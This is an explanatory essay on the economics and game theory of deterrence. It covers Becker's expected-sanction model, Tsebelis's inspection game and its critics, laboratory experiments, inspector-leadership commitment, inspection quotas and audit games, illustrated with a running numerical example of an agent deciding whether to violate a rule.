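# Can deterrence constrain an agent that models its enforcers better than they model it?

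## What deterrence depends on, and the ways an agent can know more than its enforcer

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. Tax authorities, food inspectors and competition regulators rely on it because they cannot watch everyone all the time. They check some of the people or firms they regulate, penalise the violations they find, and count on the threat of a penalty to make the rest comply. Economists and game theorists usually model deterrence as an interaction between an agent, which chooses whether to comply with a rule, and an enforcer, which inspects and punishes violations.

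The difficult case is an agent that understands its enforcer better than the enforcer understands it. A large company, for instance, might hire former tax inspectors to learn which returns draw an audit and which tricks auditors rarely spot. Such an agent may escape all deterrence or only some forms of it, depending on which part of the threat it can defeat with that knowledge.

### When violation pays

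In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that a punishment must at least outweigh the profit of the offence, and must be more severe the less certain it is. He reasoned that the profit is usually certain and immediate, while the punishment is neither.

The economist Gary Becker turned this into a model. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility (the worth to them of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources in some other way. Write Y for the income from the offence, f for the punishment in money terms, p for the probability of conviction and U for the worth of an income to the offender. Then the expected utility of offending is

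p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

Raising either p or f lowers this sum. An agent that cares only about its expected payoff regards a sure loss of 5 and a one-in-five chance of losing 25 as equally bad. For such an agent, the sum reduces to Y − pf, and the agent violates when Y is larger than pf.

Becker's p covers everything between the offence and the conviction. It helps to split it, because an enforcer can fail in two quite different ways: it may never look, or it may look and find nothing. The selection probability is the chance that the enforcer inspects the agent on a given occasion. The discovery probability is the chance that an inspection finds a violation that is there. Their product is the detection probability, and the detection probability times the size of the sanction is the expected sanction. The agent violates when

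gain > selection probability × discovery probability × sanction.

In a simple example, a violation gains the agent 5, which it keeps even if sanctioned, and the sanction is 25. If inspections find every violation and the enforcer inspects 10% of the time, the expected sanction is 2.5 and the agent gains 2.5 on average by violating. At 30%, the expected sanction is 7.5 and the agent loses 2.5 on average. The break-even rate is 5/25, so the enforcer has to inspect more than 20% of the time. If inspectors find only half of the violations they inspect, that threshold doubles to 40%. If they find only one in five, inspecting every time raises the expected sanction only to 5, which equals the gain, so the agent never has a positive reason to comply.

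Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax in 1972. Rablen remarks that their model "can be seen as little more than a specific application" of Becker's. In Sandmo's restatement in *An Evasive Topic*, the taxpayer chooses how much income to hide. Each unit hidden saves the tax rate t, but incurs a higher penalty rate θ if the authority discovers it, which happens with probability p. The taxpayer hides at least some income whenever t > pθ. This holds however much the taxpayer dislikes risk, because hiding the first small amount is such a small gamble that the dislike has almost no effect. It only affects how much more the taxpayer hides.

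If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, evasion pays on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one half, and Sandmo puts realistic audit rates well below 10%. *Why do people pay taxes* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2007) gives a range of 1% to 3%, with penalties of 0.5 to 2 times the evaded tax on top of the tax itself. Even at the top of both ranges, each pound of tax evaded gains the evader 91 pence on average, so by this arithmetic nearly everyone should evade.

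Sandmo offers several reasons why they may not. Employers in most Western countries report wages directly to the tax authority, so an employee who hides them faces near-certain discovery. Some people would feel guilty, or fear the stigma of exposure. Taxpayers may also overestimate the chance of an audit, and they decide based on the probability they perceive. An agent that models its enforcer accurately will not make this mistake, and that alone removes whatever part of its compliance depended on it.

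### Becker's case for large sanctions

Inspectors cost money, but a fine costs society roughly nothing apart from collection, because somebody else receives what the offender loses. Becker added up the harm done by offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them, and asked which combination of p and f makes the total smallest. If offenders respond only to the product pf, the enforcer can cut p, raise f to match, and get the same number of offences for less money. Nothing in the model limits this, so Becker concluded that the total is smallest with p arbitrarily close to zero and f correspondingly high. In the running example, a sanction of 25 at a 20% detection probability gives the same expected sanction as 100 at 5%, or 500 at 1%. Becker suggested that this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to convict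 rarely and punish harshly.

An agent with assets of 100 cannot pay a fine of 500, so the pure version of the argument sets the fine at the offender's entire wealth. Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, showed that when people differ in wealth, the best fine is generally below what the richest could pay and may be well below the wealth of most people.

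The basic claim describes ordinary behaviour reasonably well in at least one everyday setting. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, used traffic data from the United States and Israel and found that drivers run far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of being caught goes up. Drivers with convictions for violent or property offences ran more red lights on average, but responded to the fine about as strongly as everyone else.

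Deterrence can still fail in theory, for reasons unrelated to clever agents. *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) considers agents that can leave the regulated activity and an enforcer that can make mistakes. In its example, the enforcer judges correctly three times in four and doubles the sanction from 1 to 2. Agents that profit a lot from the activity stay in it and all comply. Agents that profit little now fear a mistaken penalty more than they value taking part, so they quit, including those that had been complying. If fewer than a third of the agents are high-profit, fewer agents comply overall. The running example rules this out by assuming that the agent cannot leave and that the enforcer never punishes a compliant agent by mistake.

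Becker's inference also treats p as a number that the enforcer picks and the agent takes as given, and we cannot assume this away in the example.

### Four kinds of advantage

Suppose the enforcer inspects on 30% of days, well above the threshold, and finds every violation when it does. Suppose also that the agent can partly forecast inspections, perhaps because it has noticed a staffing pattern that divides the days into two equal groups, one with a 50% chance of inspection and the other with a 10% chance. On the 10% days the expected sanction is only 2.5, so the agent violates on every one of them. The enforcer's average is still 30%, so the policy would look adequate from its records. Forecasting replaces the single selection probability with one that varies by day. A perfect forecaster knows exactly which days will have no inspection, and on those days no sanction, however large, will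 deter it.

An agent may instead know what inspections miss, which lowers the discovery probability. Suppose the inspection rate is still 30%, with no pattern, and there are many ways to break the rule, which inspectors detect 80% of the time on average. An agent that picked a method blindly would face an expected sanction of 0.3 × 0.8 × 25 = 6, and would comply. An agent that knows of a method inspectors detect only 10% of the time faces an expected sanction of 0.75, even if it doesn't know the inspection dates. The agent may also spend resources to lower the discovery probability further, which we call concealment.

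The sanction deters less when the agent knows whether the enforcer will follow through. Sandmo points out that the basic tax model treats discovery as if it were conviction, although a court may not uphold the authority's assessment. Enforcers also drop cases because they are expensive or embarrassing. If the enforcer carries out half of its threats, the sanction of 25 is worth 12.5 on average, and the inspection threshold rises to 40%. An enforcer that inspects half the time can still deter an agent that can't tell which threats are real, since the expected sanction is 6.25. An agent that can tell will comply when the threat is real and ignore the bluffs.

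Finally, the agent can hide its own payoffs. If the enforcer does not know the gain, which is the left side of the condition, it cannot work out what inspection rate it needs. An enforcer that believes the gain is 5 will think a 30% rate is plenty. If the gain is actually 10, the threshold is 40% and the agent violates. The enforcer may know just as little about how much the sanction hurts. Bentham warned that the same nominal punishment does not cause everyone the same pain, and Becker noted that a prison term costs more to somebody who could earn more outside. An enforcer can allow for its ignorance by inspecting more than it thinks necessary, but it pays for every extra inspection and does not know how many are enough.

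The advantages compound because the terms multiply. An agent that violates only on the quiet days, and only by the method that inspectors rarely spot, has a 1% chance of being detected. The sanction would have to exceed 500 to outweigh a gain of 5.

### Matching pennies

Game theory has terms for the ways an enforcer can respond to being predicted, and the game of matching pennies is enough to introduce them. Two players each choose heads or tails in secret. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In a version closer to law enforcement, an inspector guards one of two gates, north or south, while a smuggler chooses one to drive through. If they choose the same gate, the inspector wins 1 and the smuggler loses 1. If they choose different gates, the smuggler wins 1 and the inspector loses 1.

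A best response is the action that gives a player the best outcome, given what the other player does. If the smuggler always drives north, the inspector's best response is to guard north. The smuggler's best response to that is to drive south, the inspector's is then to guard south, and so on without end. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium here. The players can reach one only with mixed strategies, which pick among actions at random with set probabilities. If the inspector chooses a gate by tossing a fair coin, both gates are worth zero to the smuggler on average, so the smuggler has no reason to prefer either. If the smuggler also tosses a fair coin, the inspector has no reason to change strategy.

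The inspector could arrive at the same coin toss without any theory of the smuggler. Suppose the inspector guards north 70% of the time. A smuggler who knows this drives south and gets through 70% of the time, so the inspector loses an average of 0.4 per round. Guarding north 60% of the time reduces the loss to 0.2, and 50% reduces it to zero, whatever the smuggler wants or does. The fair coin is therefore the inspector's maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, call it a safety strategy. They present John von Neumann's theorem that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the most one player can guarantee winning equals the least to which the other can limit their losses. The guarantee holds even when each player knows the other's strategy.

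Random inspection stops deterring a smuggler who can learn the outcome in advance. Suppose an inspector bases each day's inspection on a fair coin toss that morning. Knowing this gives a smuggler the inspector's entire strategy but no advantage. If the smuggler can also tell how that morning's coin landed, he can evade the inspector every time.

People are not very good at choosing at random. In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins all the marbles in his school at a version of this game by judging how clever each opponent is and reasoning one step further. Eliaz and Rubinstein (2011), in *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, had 55 pairs of players at New York University play a similar game for 24 rounds. A "misleader" chose 0 or 1, and a "guesser" tried to match the choice. In theory, guessers should win half the rounds. They won about 53%, and finished ahead in 28 pairs,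 while misleaders finished ahead in 16. This may be partly because the misleaders, trying to look random, produced patterns that the guessers half noticed.

That edge is small, and it was indistinguishable from chance in a version of the experiment with neutral labels. But a large bias can produce only a small edge. Eliaz and Rubinstein calculate that if both players independently favoured the same action 60% of the time, the guesser would win only 52% of rounds. A guesser who knew the misleader's bias and always picked the favoured action would win 60%.

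Using superior knowledge can also backfire. Karlin and Peres describe a game in which only one player learns which of two payoff tables is in force, but that player must move first, in full view of the opponent. Playing the best row in each table reveals which table is in force and earns 1.5 on average against an opponent who notices, while ignoring the information earns 2.5. An agent that violates on exactly the days without inspection runs the same risk if the enforcer ever sees the pattern.

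Real inspection differs from the two gates because it costs the enforcer money. The game is therefore no longer zero-sum, and the equilibrium and maximin strategies can differ. An enforcer that feels sure the agent will comply has a reason to save money by not inspecting, and an agent that models its enforcer well will predict this. This is why an enforcer may want to commit, which means visibly binding itself in advance to an inspection policy that it will follow even when doing so is no longer in its interest. With perfect discovery, a commitment to inspect 21% of the time makes compliance the agent's best response in the running example, but merely intending to inspect that often may not.

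### Four views

Theorists who assume the enforcer cannot commit to an inspection rate argue that heavier penalties do not deter a fully strategic agent, because in the equilibrium of the inspection game the enforcer responds to a heavier penalty by inspecting less. Those who assume it can commit reply that random inspection makes prediction useless, since the agent can learn how likely an inspection is but not whether one will happen. A third group doubts that heavy penalties work even then, because a larger penalty gives the agent more reason to put effort into concealment, which makes discovery less likely. A fourth group argues that enforcers should change what they can observe, above all through third-party reporting, in which an employer or a bank, for example, sends the enforcer information about the agent.

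## The view that heavier penalties do not deter a fully strategic agent

Suppose a legislature doubles the fine for speeding. In Becker's model, speeding becomes less attractive and fewer people do it. The political scientist Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that this leaves out how the police respond. If fewer people speed, officers have less reason to patrol, and when they patrol less, speeding becomes attractive again. Tsebelis concluded that after both sides have adjusted, the heavier fine reduces the number of patrols but leaves the amount of speeding unchanged.

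The mistake, on this view, is to treat the chance of meeting a police patrol like the chance of rain, which is the same whatever people do, when it actually depends on how people drive. Tsebelis called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

### The inspection game

The argument needs only a very small game. An agent chooses whether to violate a rule, and an enforcer chooses whether to inspect, without either seeing the other's choice. Violating raises the agent's payoff by g. Inspecting lowers the enforcer's payoff by k and always finds any violation. When the enforcer finds a violation, the agent suffers a punishment p and the enforcer receives a reward r, which might be a bonus or just credit for doing the job. (Here p is the size of the punishment, not a probability as in Becker's formula.) The table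 gives the agent's payoff first and the enforcer's second.

| | Enforcer inspects | Enforcer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| Agent complies | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

The punishment is larger than the gain, and the reward is larger than the cost of inspecting. As in matching pennies, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

To find the equilibrium, let s be the probability that the agent violates and c the probability that the enforcer inspects. The agent earns g − cp on average by violating and nothing by complying. The enforcer earns sr − k on average by inspecting and nothing by not inspecting.

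If c were higher than g/p, the agent would never violate. The enforcer would then be paying for inspections that find nothing, and would stop. If c were lower than g/p, the agent would always violate, and the enforcer would do better to inspect every time. So c can only settle at exactly g/p. In the same way, an s above k/r would make the enforcer inspect every time, which would make the agent comply, and an s below k/r would make the enforcer stop inspecting, which would make the agent violate. In equilibrium, therefore,

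violation rate = k/r, and inspection rate = g/p.

The punishment affects only the inspection rate, because each player's probabilities have to leave the other player indifferent and so depend on the other player's payoffs.

In the running example, the agent gains 5 from a violation and the sanction is 25. Suppose an inspection costs the enforcer 5 and finding a violation earns it 10. Then the enforcer inspects 20% of the time and the agent violates 50% of the time. If the sanction doubles to 50, the enforcer inspects only 10% of the time and the agent still violates 50% of the time. The enforcer responds to a heavier sanction by inspecting less, so the expected sanction always equals the gain and violating is worth exactly as much as complying.

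Becker's enforcer cuts inspections only to save money. It could keep inspecting just over 20% of the time after the sanction doubled, and the agent would do much better by complying. Tsebelis's enforcer can't sustain that rate, because it wastes 5 each time it inspects an agent that always complies.

Paying the agent to comply doesn't reduce violations in this game either. If the agent receives 2 whenever it complies, the enforcer needs to inspect only 12% of the time to keep it indifferent between complying and violating, and the violation rate is still 50%. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) therefore criticizes both of the usual proposals for reducing crime, heavier penalties and better social conditions.

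The enforcer's own payoffs do affect the violation rate. If a cheaper method of inspection cuts k from 5 to 2.5, the rate falls from 50% to 25%, and doubling the reward to 20 has the same effect. Tsebelis therefore advises reducing violations by changing the incentives of whoever does the monitoring. The head of an organisation might still want heavy penalties for subordinates, but only because such penalties allow less monitoring.

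### How much rationality the argument needs

Tsebelis accepted that a heavier penalty may reduce violations in the short run. The claim is about the equilibrium, which Tsebelis argued the two sides can reach without deep reasoning. The equilibrium rates are the same if drivers and police officers simply switch to whatever has worked better for them, so drivers do not have to think about the police's motives.

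The argument also allows for some ignorance about payoffs. This helps with an odd feature of the equilibrium, which Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, illustrate with a tax evader. In equilibrium the evader earns the same from evading, complying or mixing the two, so he has no reason of his own to choose the particular mix that keeps the tax agency indifferent. The game theorist John Harsanyi proposed a solution in 1973. If everyone has some small private reason to prefer one option, each person can make a definite choice that looks random to an opponent who can't see the reason. As the private differences shrink, the overall rates approach those of the mixed equilibrium. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, later reported the same result for a game in which both sides lack information about each other, and for one in which they have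 more than two options.

The evidence for this view was weaker than the theory behind it. Tsebelis relied on the fact that empirical studies did not agree that heavier penalties reduce crime, including a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found the evidence too weak to confirm a deterrent effect. But studies of crime statistics can easily miss a real effect, especially if governments raise penalties when crime is rising. The red-light data described earlier are evidence against the view, because drivers did respond to higher fines.

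### Which assumptions the critics reject

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis had argued that it would still hold, because if the police first chose an inspection rate above g/p, people would stop violating and the police would then want to cut back. But police who can cut back after seeing how the public responds have not really moved first, so the disagreement is about whether an enforcer can commit.

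Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found that, even when both sides move at once, the result holds only for sufficiently small changes in payoffs, and only if the players choose among separate options, such as inspecting or not inspecting. In the running example, a sanction of 4 can't deter anyone from a gain of 5, even if inspection is certain, so the agent always violates. Raising the sanction to 6 reduces the violation rate to 50%, and further increases have no effect. Tsebelis recognised this threshold in discussing economic sanctions between countries, noting that the target continues its behaviour if it loses less from the sanction than it gains from the behaviour.

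The restriction to separate options is a more serious problem for the argument. Real enforcers can inspect a bit more or a bit less, and they probably start with the cheapest inspections. Suppose an extra inspection costs 5 when the enforcer inspects 20% of the time, but only 2.5 when it inspects 10% of the time. At a sanction of 25, the equilibrium is the same as before, with 20% inspection and 50% violation. At a sanction of 50, the agent is indifferent at an inspection rate of 10%, as before. But an extra inspection now costs only 2.5, and at a violation rate of 50% it would earn 5 on average, so the enforcer would want to inspect more. The two sides reach equilibrium only when the violation rate has fallen to 25%. With these rising inspection costs, doubling the sanction halves the violation rate, even though both players are fully strategic and neither commits to a strategy in advance.

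In their note *Crime and Punishment*, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) agreed that policy analysts should use game theory but denied that it always leads to the same conclusion. They argued that whether a change in a player's payoffs affects that player's own behaviour depends on how the player is linked to others, including others in a similar position. A two-by-two game omits links between members of the public because it represents them all as one agent.

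Chiarini and Marzano instead reject the assumption that the punishment and the enforcer's reward are independent, since a tax authority collects the fines it imposes. If the enforcer in the running example keeps the sanction, its reward is 25 instead of 10, and the violation rate is 5/25, or 20%. Doubling the sanction to 50 lowers the rate to 10%. The heavier penalty does deter, but it does so by strengthening the enforcer's motive to inspect, which is what Tsebelis recommended.

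The same link can also cause heavier penalties to increase violations. Chiarini and Marzano note that harsher penalties require more careful prosecution. If that extra work reduced the enforcer's net reward for finding a violation from 10 to 8, doubling the sanction would raise the violation rate from 50% to 62.5%.

Strengthening enforcers' incentives, the lever Tsebelis identifies, also has limits. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) models a society in which police may punish innocent people as well as criminals. Stronger incentives for the police reduce crime at first, but beyond some point they increase it. The inspection game can't produce this reversal because it assumes that compliant agents are never punished.

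### The Leipzig experiments

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the theory on 196 people in a laboratory at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 periods. In each period, the computer formed new groups of two thieves and two inspectors. Each thief had one inspector and could steal from the other thief, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check on their thief, and received 10 for uncovering a theft.

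The punishment for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the periods and 25 in the other half. One experiment began with the light punishment and the other with the heavy one. In theory, the heavier punishment should reduce inspection from 5/6 (83%) to 5/25 (20%) and leave theft at 5/10 (50%). The ranges below cover the middle half of the rates that Rauhut and Junker observed from period to period.

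| | Theory | Light punishment first | Heavy punishment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, punishment 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, punishment 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, punishment 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, punishment 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when the punishment rose, as Tsebelis would expect, but the drop was far smaller than his theory requires. A model with a fixed chance of detection leaves out this response altogether. Theft also fell, and the punishment affected theft more than inspection.

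The two sides may just have needed more time. They had only 15 periods at each level of punishment, and Tsebelis never denied a short-run effect. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) compared 196 participants' behaviour with a learning model in which players respond to how often their opponents have chosen each action so far. He found that people learn only slowly in this situation.

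Rauhut and Junker preferred to explain the results by imperfect reasoning, and tested this explanation in simulations. Their simulated thieves and inspectors knew nothing about each other's payoffs. They remembered all their past encounters, calculated how often their opponents had inspected or stolen, and chose the action with the highest payoff at that rate. When the agents made no errors, 1,000 rounds produced average rates of theft and inspection close to the theoretical ones, although the rates fluctuated widely. This supports Tsebelis's claim that the equilibrium doesn't require players to understand much about their opponents.

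The researchers then added random errors in two ways. In the first model, the players misjudged how often their opponents inspected or stole. If their estimates were pure guesswork, the theft rate became g/p, so raising the punishment from 6 to 25 cut theft from 83% to 20%. In the second, errors affected the whole decision, and with enough of them both theft and inspection moved towards 50%. The first model did not match the laboratory results at any level of error, but the second came close when about half of the decision was random.

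Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters crime because people's rationality is limited. Their data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. The fit depends on the kind of randomness they chose, as they acknowledge, and a model that pulls every rate towards 50% will tend to fit data in which most rates are already near 50%. Guilt about stealing or enjoyment of catching thieves would also appear as error in such a model.

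*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested the other half of the theory with 200 participants. In theory, raising the inspectors' reward should reduce theft without changing how often they inspect. Theft did fall, which is encouraging for Tsebelis's advice, but the inspectors also inspected more. Contrary to the theory, people in both roles responded to their own incentives as well as their opponents'.

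### What people infer from the size of a sanction

In Tsebelis's equilibrium, an agent who learns that the penalty has gone up should expect fewer inspections. But someone could just as reasonably infer from a harsh penalty that the authorities are serious and will inspect closely. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) used an online experiment with 675 participants in groups of three to measure which inference people draw.

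One member of each group could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. A second member chose the probability that the group would detect this, from 25% to 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. The sanction ranged from 100 to 1,900 points. In some groups the second member also set the sanction, in others the third member set it, and in the rest the computer drew it at random. The potential taker knew the sanction but not the detection probability, and could earn money by correctly guessing the probability for each possible sanction.

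Higher sanctions went with higher detection probabilities when a person had chosen the sanction, but the two were unrelated when the computer had drawn it. Neither pattern matches the drop in inspection that Tsebelis predicts. However, the experiment differs from the inspection game in that nobody received money for catching a taker, so enforcers who paid for detection presumably wanted to protect the donation or to punish. People also rarely chose severe sanctions, and only 4 of 151 groups picked the highest.

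The potential takers' guesses about the probability of detection barely changed with the sanction. On average, their guesses at the highest and lowest sanctions were within about five percentage points of each other, however the sanction was set. This was partly because they disagreed. About 34% expected more detection at higher sanctions, 33% expected less, 20% expected no difference and the rest had no clear pattern. They still took the money less often when the sanction was higher, so they were responding to its severity much as Becker's offenders do. An agent that understood these enforcers would have taken a deliberately high sanction as a warning of closer checking, but would have inferred nothing about checking from a randomly drawn one.

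### What a better reasoner would do

The Leipzig results suggest that punishment can deter an agent that reasons well, at least when the agent is one of many, which counts against the view that punishment works only because people reason imperfectly. Suppose one added participant had known exactly how often the inspectors inspected. At a punishment of 6, they inspected roughly 48% to 64% of the time, so the expected sanction was always below 4 and this participant would have stolen every time. At a punishment of 25, they inspected at least 31% of the time in the ranges above, so the expected sanction was nearly 8 or more. The added participant would never have stolen, while ordinary participants still stole in more than a third of periods.

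The simulations do not contradict this view, because Rauhut and Junker gave both sides the same amount of error. The heavier punishment could deter our imaginary participant because the inspectors did not reduce inspections as much as the theory predicts. One thief among many has almost no effect on how often inspectors inspect, so that thief can treat the inspection rate as more or less fixed.

The outcome is different for an agent large enough to shape what the enforcer sees, such as the only big company in an inspector's district. Suppose the enforcer inspects only when the recent violation rate makes an inspection worth its cost. If an inspection costs 5 and catching a violation earns 10, the enforcer inspects only if it expects a violation more than half the time. An agent that works this out can violate at random on 49% of occasions. An inspection would then earn 4.9 on average and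 cost 5, so the enforcer never inspects. The agent gains 2.45 per occasion, compared with zero in Tsebelis's equilibrium, whether the sanction is 25 or 2,500.

This agent would have to learn where the enforcer's threshold lies, and it might be punished sometimes while learning. Its advantage also depends on the enforcer caring only about its own gains and losses. Against such an enforcer, heavy penalties fail for much the reason Tsebelis gave, and the agent's good reasoning makes the failure worse. The agent's advantage comes entirely from the enforcer's willingness to stop inspecting when it no longer gains from it, so the agent would have no advantage over an enforcer that had committed to inspect 21% of the time regardless.

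## The view that committed random inspection makes prediction useless

An enforcer that stops inspecting whenever inspections stop paying is easy to manipulate. Game theorists working on arms control in the 1960s asked what happens if the enforcer gives up the option to stop. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, studied a game in which one player has promised to perform a duty and the other, the inspector, may check from time to time. He assumed that the inspector can announce a mixed strategy in advance.

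*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, uses the term "leader" for an inspector that announces a strategy and commits to it. Theorists who favour inspector leadership argue that an agent gains nothing by predicting such an inspector, because the inspector has already told it everything anyone can know in advance.

### Announcing the inspection rate

The running example can show the value of an announcement only if the enforcer cares about violations as well as about catching them. Suppose each violation harms the enforcer by 10, whether or not an inspector finds it. The other payoffs are unchanged. The agent gains 5 from a violation and loses 25 if caught, while the enforcer loses 5 for each inspection and gains 10 for each violation it catches.

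Without commitment, the harm from violations has no effect on behaviour, because inspecting does not undo it. The enforcer still inspects 20% of the time and the agent still violates 50% of the time. On average, the enforcer gains as much from inspecting as it loses, and violations do an average of 5 units of harm per occasion, so the enforcer's payoff is −5.

Suppose the enforcer announces that it will inspect 21% of the time, and the agent believes it. A violation would gain the agent 5 but bring an expected sanction of 5.25, so the agent always complies. The enforcer suffers no harm from violations, but loses 1.05 per occasion, on average, to inspections that never find anything. As it lowers the rate toward 20%, this loss approaches 1.

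The enforcer inspects almost exactly as often with commitment as without it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that in a general two-by-two game of this kind, the equilibrium inspection probability and the agent's payoff are the same in both cases. Only the enforcer is better off with commitment, because it continues to inspect a compliant agent and so keeps the agent compliant.

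Heavier penalties also become useful again. If the sanction doubles to 50, the enforcer can announce an inspection rate just above 10% and halve its costs without allowing any violations. This is Becker's argument for large sanctions, with the added requirement that the enforcer commit to the lower rate.

Commitment also means that the enforcer should worry about agents that underestimate the inspection rate, rather than those that predict it accurately. If the rate is 21%, an agent that models the enforcer perfectly will comply, but one that believes the rate is 15% will violate and lose 0.25 on average each time. The enforcer therefore wants the agent to understand its policy as well as possible. This matters more as the rate gets closer to 20%, because a smaller underestimate is then enough to make the agent violate.

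The big company that violated on 49% of occasions, just rarely enough that a cost-conscious enforcer would not inspect, would lose about 0.12 per occasion by doing the same against an enforcer committed to inspecting 21% of the time. Such a company might try to commit first by making it known that it will violate 49% of the time whatever the enforcer does. Maschler ruled this out by assuming that a player who has promised to comply cannot explicitly threaten to break the promise. Von Stengel gives a similar reason, that the agent has a legal obligation and so cannot openly declare that it will violate. This barrier is legal and diplomatic, since the mathematics would allow either side to commit first. It also seems easy to get around, because an agent can build up a record of violating at the rate it wants the enforcer to expect without announcing anything. The enforcer's best protection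 is to have committed already, so that it ignores the record.

### Enforcers that profit from violations

An enforcer with the power to commit might not use it to end violations. If the harm of 10 is removed, the enforcer resembles a private parking company that earns money from fines and does not mind where people park. At an inspection rate just above 20%, the agent never violates, and the company spends about 1 per occasion on inspections. Just below 20%, the agent always violates, and the company makes nearly 1 per occasion because each inspection costs 5 and earns 10. The company would therefore do best to announce a rate just below 20%, which deters no violations.

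Von Stengel's result excludes such enforcers because it requires the enforcer to prefer compliance to violation at the threshold rate. In the running example, with a harm of 10, the enforcer meets this requirement unless its reward for a catch exceeds 50. Tsebelis advised raising the enforcer's reward, which works if the enforcer cannot commit, but a large enough reward gives an enforcer that can commit a reason to encourage the violations it is supposed to prevent.

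### Fixed quotas of inspections

Inspectorates often have a budget for a fixed number of visits rather than a percentage, and an agent can count the visits. In von Stengel's main model, an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the agent sees each inspection. In the version with leadership, a "roulette wheel" with known probabilities determines whether an inspection takes place in each period. The game ends if the inspector catches a violation.

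The smallest case has one inspection and two days. If the visit comes on the first day, the agent can safely violate on the second and gain 5. If it does not, the agent knows the visit will come on the second day and complies then. Let p be the probability of a visit on the first day. Complying on the first day is worth 5p to the agent, because with probability p it can violate safely on the second. Violating on the first day is worth 5 − 25p. The two are equal when p is 1/6, so the inspector sets p at 1/6 or slightly above. The agent complies on the first day and then, one time in six, violates on the second.

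The same pattern holds for any number of days. The agent complies while the inspector has visits left and violates every day after the last one. With two inspections in ten days and the payoffs of the running example, von Stengel's formulas give a 13% chance of a visit on the first day and an average of about 1.2 violations over the ten days. Inspecting each day independently with a probability of 21% would use 2.1 inspections on average, barely more than the quota, and would prevent all violations. The quota fails because the agent can learn from past visits. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency and a public randomising device instead of a fixed number of inspections.

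His model also suits an enforcer with poor information, because the probabilities on the wheel depend only on how many days and inspections remain. The inspector doesn't need to know how many violations the agent has already got away with, which inspectors usually cannot know. This works only if the penalty for a violation is proportional to what the agent would have gained from it. Von Stengel's example is the theft of nuclear material in small amounts, where the most valuable theft may be the one that completes a bomb. The penalty for that theft would have to be proportionally larger.

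Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, announcing the inspection procedure in advance leads the agent to comply even when inspectors sometimes raise false alarms.

### Deciding what to inspect

The discussion so far has covered only one thing to inspect. A hospital that wants to stop its staff from reading patients' records without good reason has thousands of records to monitor, some more tempting than others. Blocki, Christin and colleagues worked out how such an enforcer should divide its attention in *Audit Games* (2013).

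The starting point is an existing model called a security game. A defender has too few guards or inspectors to cover every target, and commits to a probability of covering each one. An attacker learns these probabilities and attacks the target with the highest expected gain. Games in which one side commits and the other responds are called Stackelberg games.

Suppose an employee would gain 5 from reading a neighbour's record and 10 from reading a celebrity's, and the sanction for either is 25. Deterring both takes audit rates above 20% and 40%, or 60% in total. If the hospital can manage only 50% in total, at least one violation will be worth committing. To steer the employee towards the neighbour's record, the hospital must audit the celebrity's at least 20 percentage points more often, so that it is no more attractive. The best it can do is 15% for the neighbour and 35% for the celebrity.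 Reading either record is then worth 1.25 to the employee, and shifting slightly more auditing to the celebrity's record makes the neighbour's the better choice.

The same method works with more targets. For each target, the defender finds its best audit probabilities among those that make that target the attacker's best choice. It then adopts whichever set gives it the best outcome.

Blocki and colleagues added the size of the punishment as a choice, which the security game leaves out. In the hospital example, a sanction slightly above 30 would deter both kinds of snooping within the 50% budget. But in their model, a hospital that punishes severely creates a fearful workplace and loses productivity, even if nobody breaks the rules. Becker's reason for setting fines as high as possible therefore does not apply.

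Choosing the punishment and the inspection probabilities together makes the best policy much harder to compute. The attacker's expected loss is the inspection probability multiplied by the punishment, and when both can vary, a search that makes repeated small improvements may stop at a policy far from the best. Blocki and colleagues found an algorithm that comes as close to the best policy as the defender likes, and its running time grows only moderately with the number of targets and the precision required.

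They also drew on computer security to justify assuming that the attacker knows the policy. Security engineers distrust "security through obscurity", meaning protection that fails once an attacker learns how the system works. If an audit policy is optimal against a fully informed employee, the employee can discover only the outcome of the next draw.

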